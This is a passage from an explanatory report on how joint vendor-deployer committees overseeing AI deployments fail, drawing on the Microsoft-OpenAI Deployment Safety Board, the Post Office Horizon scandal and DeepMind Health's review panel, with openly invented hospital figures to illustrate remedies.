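The verdict did not settle any of this. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, claimed that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a for-profit business. As the trial began, Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and return OpenAI to non-profit status. OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing that Microsoft was a defendant on only one claim, that it had aided and abetted the breach of charitable trust.

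Testimony about the safety board was relevant mainly to Altman's honesty and to whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was advisory and that the judge accepted it the same day. She also dismissed the claims against Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Because the verdict was about timing, the court did not decide whether Altman misled Murati or whether the joint board worked.

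An earlier investigation doesn't establish whether a review was skipped. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of OpenAI's new directors, said the firm had found no safety concerns that required a change of leadership, The Decoder reports. Toner objected that OpenAI had not published the full results. Even if the conclusion was correct, it only concerns whether Altman should have lost his job.

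### Who could have enforced a review

The board had some influence. It had approved only one of the three enhancements when Altman reported that it had approved all three, so approval wasn't automatic. An employee raised the missing clearance in India with a director, and Murati checked whether the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, so both probably regarded the review as more than a formality.

None of this is a power to stop a release. To enforce a review, a committee must know that a release is coming, be able to block it, and be able to penalize anyone who goes ahead anyway. The two episodes suggest that the Deployment Safety Board was weak in all three respects.

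The board relied on the companies to submit models for review. Microsoft did not do so before the test in India, and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether OpenAI had to. The people with the most to gain from a quick release could therefore decide whether the board heard about it.

Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the board had technical control over the release, either. Microsoft ran Bing and already had the model. If the software had required a release code from the board before the public could use a new model, Microsoft would have had to break a rule deliberately and visibly to release one without approval. As it was, a team could start a test without anyone from the board taking part.

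The only visible consequence came from OpenAI's directors rather than the safety board. They dismissed Altman about a year after the Indian test, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The safety reviews were only part of a long list of complaints, and Altman was back within days. The directors also had no authority over Microsoft, which had run the test. A joint committee that relies on one company's directors to punish breaches has no protection against a breach by the other company.

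The lesson for the invented hospital group is that the deployer needs watching too. The group's charter mostly covers a vendor changing a model without telling anyone. But a hospital could start using a new version on one ward before the committee had approved it, particularly if the vendor had supplied it for testing. Whichever side is about to introduce a model into patient care should have to notify the committee.

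Two episodes support only limited conclusions. They became public because OpenAI's directors fell out with its chief executive and a co-founder sued, whereas reviews that went smoothly left no similar public record. One review skipped by Microsoft would mean the process was fairly reliable if the board carried out 50 reviews, but not if it carried out five, and the companies haven't published the number. The one approval out of three doesn't give a rejection rate either, because the board may have been waiting for more evidence on the other two.

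The case also can't show whether the reviews made GPT-4 safer. That would require knowing what the board asked the companies to change and what would have happened otherwise. Microsoft is also an unusual deployer, since few hospitals or banks have invested in their vendor, run its models on their own computers and had enough bargaining power to share in its release decisions. Even a deployer this strong had a board with weak enforcement, so a smaller one shouldn't assume that a seat on a committee will be enough. But a smaller deployer might find the rules easier to follow, since it would have no copy of the model to release early.

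### Whether the board still exists

Microsoft's statement shows that the board was operating in October 2023 and that the companies expected its process to evolve. Their relationship has changed a great deal since then. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business, and the two companies signed a new agreement. According to their public summary, an independent panel will verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of work. The summary doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board.

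The omission is weak evidence that the board no longer exists. The summary mainly covers money, intellectual property and computing, and a safety procedure could easily continue under a separate document. The new panel isn't a replacement, because deciding whether a model counts as artificial general intelligence is different from deciding whether it is safe to release. The trial testimony doesn't settle whether the board still exists, since it concerned events in 2022 and 2023. The board's present status is unclear, and a deployer that wants to copy it should treat Microsoft's description as a record of how it worked in 2023.

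## How joint committees fail, and what can replace them

A joint committee fails when it does not stop a harmful change from going live or a known fault from continuing. In one obvious case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. A committee can also fail even if it meets on schedule and keeps good minutes.

The main evidence comes from two older software cases: Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, and Streams, DeepMind's app at the Royal Free hospitals. Neither system used AI at the time, so the cases are evidence about how organisations behave. No study has counted how often each failure below occurs, and all figures for hospitals are invented.

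| Failure | Cause | Sign | Remedy | Cost of the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Bypass:** a change goes live without the committee's decision | Whoever wants the change decides whether the committee hears about it | The logs show a version that the minutes don't mention | A technical lock keeps out versions the committee hasn't approved | Engineering work, and a slower start for harmless trials |
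| **Approval without scrutiny:** members vote for changes they haven't examined | Too many papers, and too little time or expertise | Nobody asks questions, sets conditions or wants more tests | Shorter agendas, and an occasional planted fault in the papers | Some updates wait, and someone has to prepare the planted fault |
| **Dependence on the vendor's evidence:** the committee sees only what the vendor measures | The vendor runs the system and holds the logs | Every figure in the papers comes from the vendor | The deployer runs its own tests and checks live results | Dozens of staff hours a month |
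| **Delay:** the decision comes too late to prevent most of the harm | There is no deadline, or nobody has to respond to an alarm | The time from first report to decision grows | Deadlines, and a named person for each alarm | More false alarms, and some decisions on thin evidence |
| **Missing items:** a change never reaches the agenda | It looks too small, or comes from another supplier | Staff mention features that aren't on the deployer's list | New AI features stay off until the deployer turns them on | Useful features arrive late |
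| **Shared silence:** both sides know of a fault and don't tell the people it affects | Disclosure would hurt both organisations | The minutes discuss reputation, but nobody has the job of telling those people | A compulsory report to those people and to an outside body | Legal claims, bad publicity and some false alarms |

### Bypass and easy approval

A lock is the strongest remedy for bypass because it doesn't depend on anyone's good faith. The hospital group can't put one on the vendor's servers, but its own records system could reject drafts from any version that isn't on an approved list. This works only if the vendor changes the version's identifier whenever it changes the model, a filter or the instructions. The lock also needs an emergency override for security fixes, and each use should alert every committee member.

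Approval without scrutiny is harder to spot, because a conscientious committee may also never reject anything if its vendor is careful. Suppose that 10% of updates are harmful and that a conscientious committee catches 65% of those. Ignoring false alarms, it would approve 20 updates in a row about 26% of the time. It would approve 50 in a row only about 3.5% of the time, but at four major updates a year, a run of 50 takes more than 12 years.

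Planting a fault is a quicker way to check whether the committee is working. Once a year, an outside evaluator could prepare test results for a fictitious version, with wrong doses in the children's letters, and the chair could put them on the agenda as usual. If the members approve the version, the chair learns that the committee has a problem without putting any patient at risk. Members may resent being tricked, so they should agree to the test in advance without knowing its date.

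### When the vendor explains its own faults

Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run local Post Office branches. The Post Office pursued many of them for losses shown in its Horizon accounting system, and prosecuted some. In 2019 the High Court examined the system's faults in a case subpostmasters brought. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published the judgment.

One episode involving Horizon shows the danger of relying on the vendor's evidence. In November 2007 the system wrongly recorded that a branch had sold $1,000 of foreign currency, worth £484. With the Post Office's permission, Fujitsu inserted an opposite entry that the branch couldn't see. A Fujitsu employee wrote that it was "best that the branch is not advised". The branch's accounts then showed a loss of $1,000, which Fujitsu recorded as apparently genuine and unconnected with the correction.

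The judge found that the correction had made matters worse. Fujitsu had entered one correction for $1,000 and another for just over $2,000, and the difference roughly matched the branch's new loss. The Post Office's barrister disputed this at the trial, but a Fujitsu witness had already accepted it. In another case, Fujitsu staff blamed a fault on the user, although the judge saw nothing in the records to suggest the user had caused it.

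The Post Office had approved the 2007 correction in advance, but nobody there seems to have compared the two amounts. A hospital group that lets its vendor repair faulty letters should check a sample of the repaired letters itself, especially if the vendor blames the doctors for the remaining errors.

### Delay, and changes that nobody mentions

A slow committee can do harm by delaying a good update as well as by leaving a fault in place. If an update would remove 150 faulty drafts a month, three months of unnecessary delay leaves doctors 450 more to catch. The committee should measure delay from the first report on a ward, because counting from when the item reaches the agenda leaves out the weeks the report spent in somebody's inbox.

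Fraser (2019), the judge in the subpostmasters' case, describes in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* a fault that began in July 2011, when Fujitsu changed how Horizon archived old records. Some temporary figures from late 2010 stayed in the system and reappeared in branch accounts a year later. By 2013 Fujitsu had identified 14 branches with the problem, one of which showed a loss of £9,799.88.

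The two branches with the largest discrepancies told the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts but didn't ask Fujitsu to investigate. The false figures returned the following year. A branch's report then reached Fujitsu on 25 February 2013, and its engineers found the cause by 28 February. The timeline comes from a Fujitsu specialist whom Fraser criticised for shifting blame onto others, but it describes the kind of delay that joint oversight is meant to prevent. The deployer had received complaints more than a year before one reached the vendor, which could find the cause.

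Few definitions of a major update would include a change to archiving rules. A committee is more likely to catch a fault caused by such a change through complaints, so the deployer should report every unexplained error to the committee, even those it has already fixed.

AI features added to existing software create another gap in oversight. In an invented example, the company that supplies the hospital group's patient-record software adds a button that summarises a patient's stay. Thirty of the 200 doctors start pasting the summaries into half of their discharge letters. That makes 750 letters a month that no committee has reviewed. The discharge tool's committee might see fewer corrections and conclude that its tool had improved.

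A joint committee can't solve this alone, because the records supplier isn't a party to the committee's contract. The hospital group's internal AI committee has to keep a list of AI features across all suppliers, and each supplier's contract should require new features to be off by default. Because reviews take time, low-risk features will have to get only a quick check, but a button that writes text for a patient's letter needs a full review.

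### The Horizon meeting of October 2010

Shared silence is the most worrying failure because it can happen even when the vendor and the deployer are cooperating well. In 2010 the Post Office was moving its branches to a new version of Horizon, Horizon Online, which had a fault in its end-of-period accounts. If a branch's cash didn't match its records, Horizon gave the option of moving the difference into a holding account. A subpostmaster who pressed "cancel" and carried on in the same session would see the difference disappear and believe that the books balanced, but the difference remained in the Post Office's central accounts.

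Staff of both organisations met about this in early October 2010. The trial index dated Fujitsu's notes of the meeting, *Receipts/Payments Mismatch issue notes*, to 2012, but the judge thought 2010 more likely, and an email that forwarded notes of that name on 8 October 2010 supports this. The judgment gives ten attendees, at least one of them from the Post Office. The attendance list in the notes shows six people from the Post Office's service, security, network, IT and finance teams, and four from Fujitsu.

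The notes give the number of affected branches as "circa 40" and the overall loss as about £20,000. Fraser later found that the fault had affected about 60 branches. Under impact, the notes list a possible loss of confidence in Horizon "if widely known" and a "potential impact upon ongoing legal cases" in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. They also warn that the fault could give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for future discrepancies.

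The group considered three ways to deal with the accounts:

- **Change the branch's figures.** Fujitsu would put the missing difference back. The group worried about accusations of tampering and about changing a branch's data without telling it.
- **Correct the central accounts.** The Post Office would then recover or refund the money through its normal process. This might reveal to branches that Horizon could lose data.
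- **Write off the loss.** The Post Office would absorb about £20,000, but some subpostmasters might never receive money they were due.

The group recommended correcting the central accounts. As a technical meeting, it did several things well. It planned to install a fix in every branch by 21 October, and it asked Fujitsu why it had taken so long to escalate a fault that began in May. Horizon had been producing error codes that should have alerted Fujitsu's staff, but Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu specialist at the meeting, doubted that anyone had acted on them. The group also assigned someone to ask the communications team what to tell branches.

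But the Post Office did not publicise the bug to subpostmasters at the time, and the judge called the notes "a most disturbing document". He found that both organisations had wanted to keep the information to themselves to avoid a loss of confidence in Horizon. A Fujitsu witness also cited the risk that dishonest subpostmasters might exploit the fault. That risk could justify silence only until the repair was in place about two weeks later.

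The deployer had another reason to stay quiet, because it had at least as much to lose from disclosure as the vendor. Computer Weekly reports that Rob Wilson, the head of the criminal law team, warned in an email that investigating Horizon would make it inappropriate to start or continue prosecutions.

The meeting may not have been a joint committee, since the notes contain no reference to a charter or a contractual power to decide. It still shows that bringing both sides together doesn't protect people who aren't there. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry concluded in its first volume that a number of employees of both organisations knew Horizon Online had bugs that created false gains and losses. The inquiry has yet to publish its remaining volumes and is giving the people it criticises a chance to respond, so it has made no final findings about those who attended.

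### What outside reporting would have changed

One attendee, Alan Simpson of the Post Office's security team, did raise concerns internally. On Friday 8 October, he sent the notes to Wilson and warned that the proposed solutions might affect future prosecutions. Wilson forwarded them that afternoon to Jarnail Singh, the solicitor handling the prosecution of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whose trial began the following Monday.

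The prosecution didn't tell Misra's lawyers about the fault. At a hearing of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), Singh denied any cover-up and said he couldn't recall receiving the email. However, a copy of one attachment has his name in its file path and shows a print time nine minutes after Wilson sent it. The inquiry's barrister pointed out that the Post Office had since conceded in the Court of Appeal that it should have disclosed the fault. Misra went to prison while pregnant, and the court eventually overturned her conviction.

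Suppose a rule had required the two organisations to report any fault in branch accounts within five working days of understanding it. The report would have gone to the affected branches, an outside body and anyone in a legal dispute over Horizon's figures. Jenkins drafted an explanation of the fault on 28 September, so the deadline would have been 5 October, six days before the trial.

This might not have changed the verdict. The charges against Misra concerned years before Horizon Online existed, so this fault can't explain the losses in her branch. But her lawyers would have had new evidence that Horizon could show a branch false accounts without warning. They could also have asked Jenkins, who had given a witness statement in her case, what other faults he knew about.

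Outside scrutiny did make a difference. Second Sight, a firm of investigators that the Post Office had commissioned, described the fault in a report in July 2013, almost three years after the meeting. Lawyers acting for the Post Office then reviewed past convictions to see whether the prosecution should have disclosed such faults.

The Post Office argued at the 2019 trial that it had been unnecessary and inappropriate to tell subpostmasters about two other Horizon bugs. Its expert thought that users gain little from details of a system they don't need to understand, and that repairing a bug is better than sending more messages. This argument is reasonable for a bug that doesn't affect the user, but the judge rejected it for bugs that had altered people's accounts, because a subpostmaster needs no technical training to understand that the software caused a shortfall.

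A hospital group could face a similar conflict. It might discipline a doctor for signing a letter that omitted an allergy while its committee is discussing the filter that deleted the allergy. The charter should require the committee to tell anyone facing discipline, a claim or a prosecution about any known fault that may be relevant. It should also require the committee to report serious faults to an outside safety body by a fixed date, even if its members disagree about the cause. Reporting early will sometimes cause needless alarm, and a vendor's lawyers may advise its engineers to write less down. An exact deadline and a short standard form reduce that problem but won't remove it.

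### Three substitutes

| Substitute | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract rights that the deployer uses alone | The deployer can act at once, without a meeting | It may lack the staff or evidence to use them |
| A committee that many customers share | It can see patterns across sites, and costs each customer little | The majority may approve an update that harms one customer |
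| An independent panel | It can publish what both organisations would prefer to hide | It can't normally stop an update |

**Contract rights** include notice of changes, access to logs, and the right to reject an update or keep an old version. They suit a deployer with a capable technical team and a vendor that won't agree to shared decisions. They do little to stop both parties from staying silent about a fault if the deployer itself wants to hide it, as the Post Office had reason to.

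**A shared committee** divides the work among deployers and saves the vendor time. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same discharge tool and choose five people to represent them on the committee for four hours a month each. That averages one hour a month per hospital. If the vendor sends three people, also for four hours each, it spends 12 hours a month instead of the 240 it would need for 20 separate committees.

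The hospitals won't always want the same thing. An update may improve letters at 19 general hospitals but put wrong doses into letters at the one children's hospital, which would be outvoted. Each hospital should therefore keep the right to delay an update to its own service. Customers that compete with each other, such as banks, would also have to avoid discussing prices to comply with competition law.

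A fault is harder to hide from the public when 20 organisations know about it. If each had an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 88%. The real figure would probably be lower, because their decisions wouldn't be fully independent: all of them might fear the same bad publicity.

### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind's panel is a good test of an independent panel because it had unusual freedom. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote that the company decided which fields it needed, then looked for people with expertise and a reputation for integrity. It appointed nine people he had not known before. They were unpaid at first but had £50,000 a year for support staff and outside experts of their choosing. They signed no confidentiality agreements. In its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017)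 described its access as "almost unfettered".

The panel hired a security firm, which found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium. It also hired lawyers to examine how DeepMind had used patients' records from the Royal Free. They found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its agreements or breached confidence, but the panel criticised the original data agreement as unclear. Its clinical reviewers thought DeepMind hadn't always appreciated how hard it would be to introduce a new approach in hospitals.

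The panel had no role in reviewing the Royal Free and didn't discuss the data with it, so it could examine only one side of the relationship. It also came too late to prevent the 2015 transfer of records.

By June 2018, when the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published its second report, DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses and greatly expanded its work with patients. The report set out 12 principles for judging the company each year, such as transparency and reasonable profit. Experts commissioned by the panel advised DeepMind to analyse the hazards of every change to Streams, which is much the same work a joint committee does.

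The panel's biggest concern was DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, which also owns Google. DeepMind had made ethical commitments that went beyond what the law required, and the panel asked, "could this all be ended?" It recommended that DeepMind find ways to make those commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

The panel depended on such a commitment. Under terms agreed by 2018, a DeepMind executive had the final say on new members, who would serve a year at a time, normally for up to three years. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel ended. Its members had identified the danger five months earlier but had no power to prevent it.

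An independent panel can therefore find and publish problems, but it needs protection from the company it examines. The vendor and the deployer could jointly fund it for a fixed term, let it examine both of them, and agree that neither can close it alone. With the 2017 budget and the £6,157 annual fee that members had agreed by 2018, a nine-person panel would cost about £105,000 a year. One small hospital could not afford that, but 100 sharing the cost would pay about £1,050 each.

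### Whether only large deployers can have a joint committee

A sceptic could argue that joint committees are irrelevant to most deployers:

1. A committee takes up about as much of a vendor's time for a small customer as for a large one.
2. The vendor will therefore offer one only to customers that pay enough to justify it.
3. A small deployer that did get seats would often lack the staff to test updates, so it would end up approving whatever the vendor recommended.
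4. Standard contract rights and regulation can protect every customer without separate negotiations.

Therefore, small deployers should press for standard rights or better regulation instead of a committee.

The argument about time is strong. If a vendor had 1,000 customers and three of its staff each spent four hours a month on every customer's committee, the work would take 12,000 hours a month, or about 80 full-time staff. The public record also fits the argument, since the best-documented arrangements involve Microsoft and British government departments with large contracts.

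The last premise is weaker, because a 60-bed hospital with a right to reject updates still has to find out which ones are harmful. Regulation has gaps too. The EU's duties for high-risk AI may not cover a discharge tool, and a regulator is unlikely to notice that a tool works badly with one hospital's template.

A shared committee answers much of the objection about time. If the 1,000 customers formed 50 groups of 20, the vendor would need only 600 hours a month, or about four full-time staff. The groups could also pay for an analyst whom no small member could afford alone. A vendor may still refuse, so customers would probably have to organise through a trade body or purchasing group before signing their contracts.

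Small deployers might also benefit from a large customer's committee, since a vendor that runs one version for everyone will repair a fault for everyone. But the vendor could fix the fault only for the large customer, or adjust the tool to suit that customer's patients. A standard duty to tell all customers about serious faults would stop the vendor from hiding them from smaller deployers.

The argument is a good reason not to give every small deployer its own committee, but it doesn't rule out shared oversight. A small hospital should first ask for notice of changes, a right to delay updates and prompt warnings about faults, because it can use all three without a meeting. If an AI tool could injure a patient, the hospital should also look for other customers of the vendor to form a committee with. For a tool that only drafts minutes of staff meetings, these three protections are probably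 enough.
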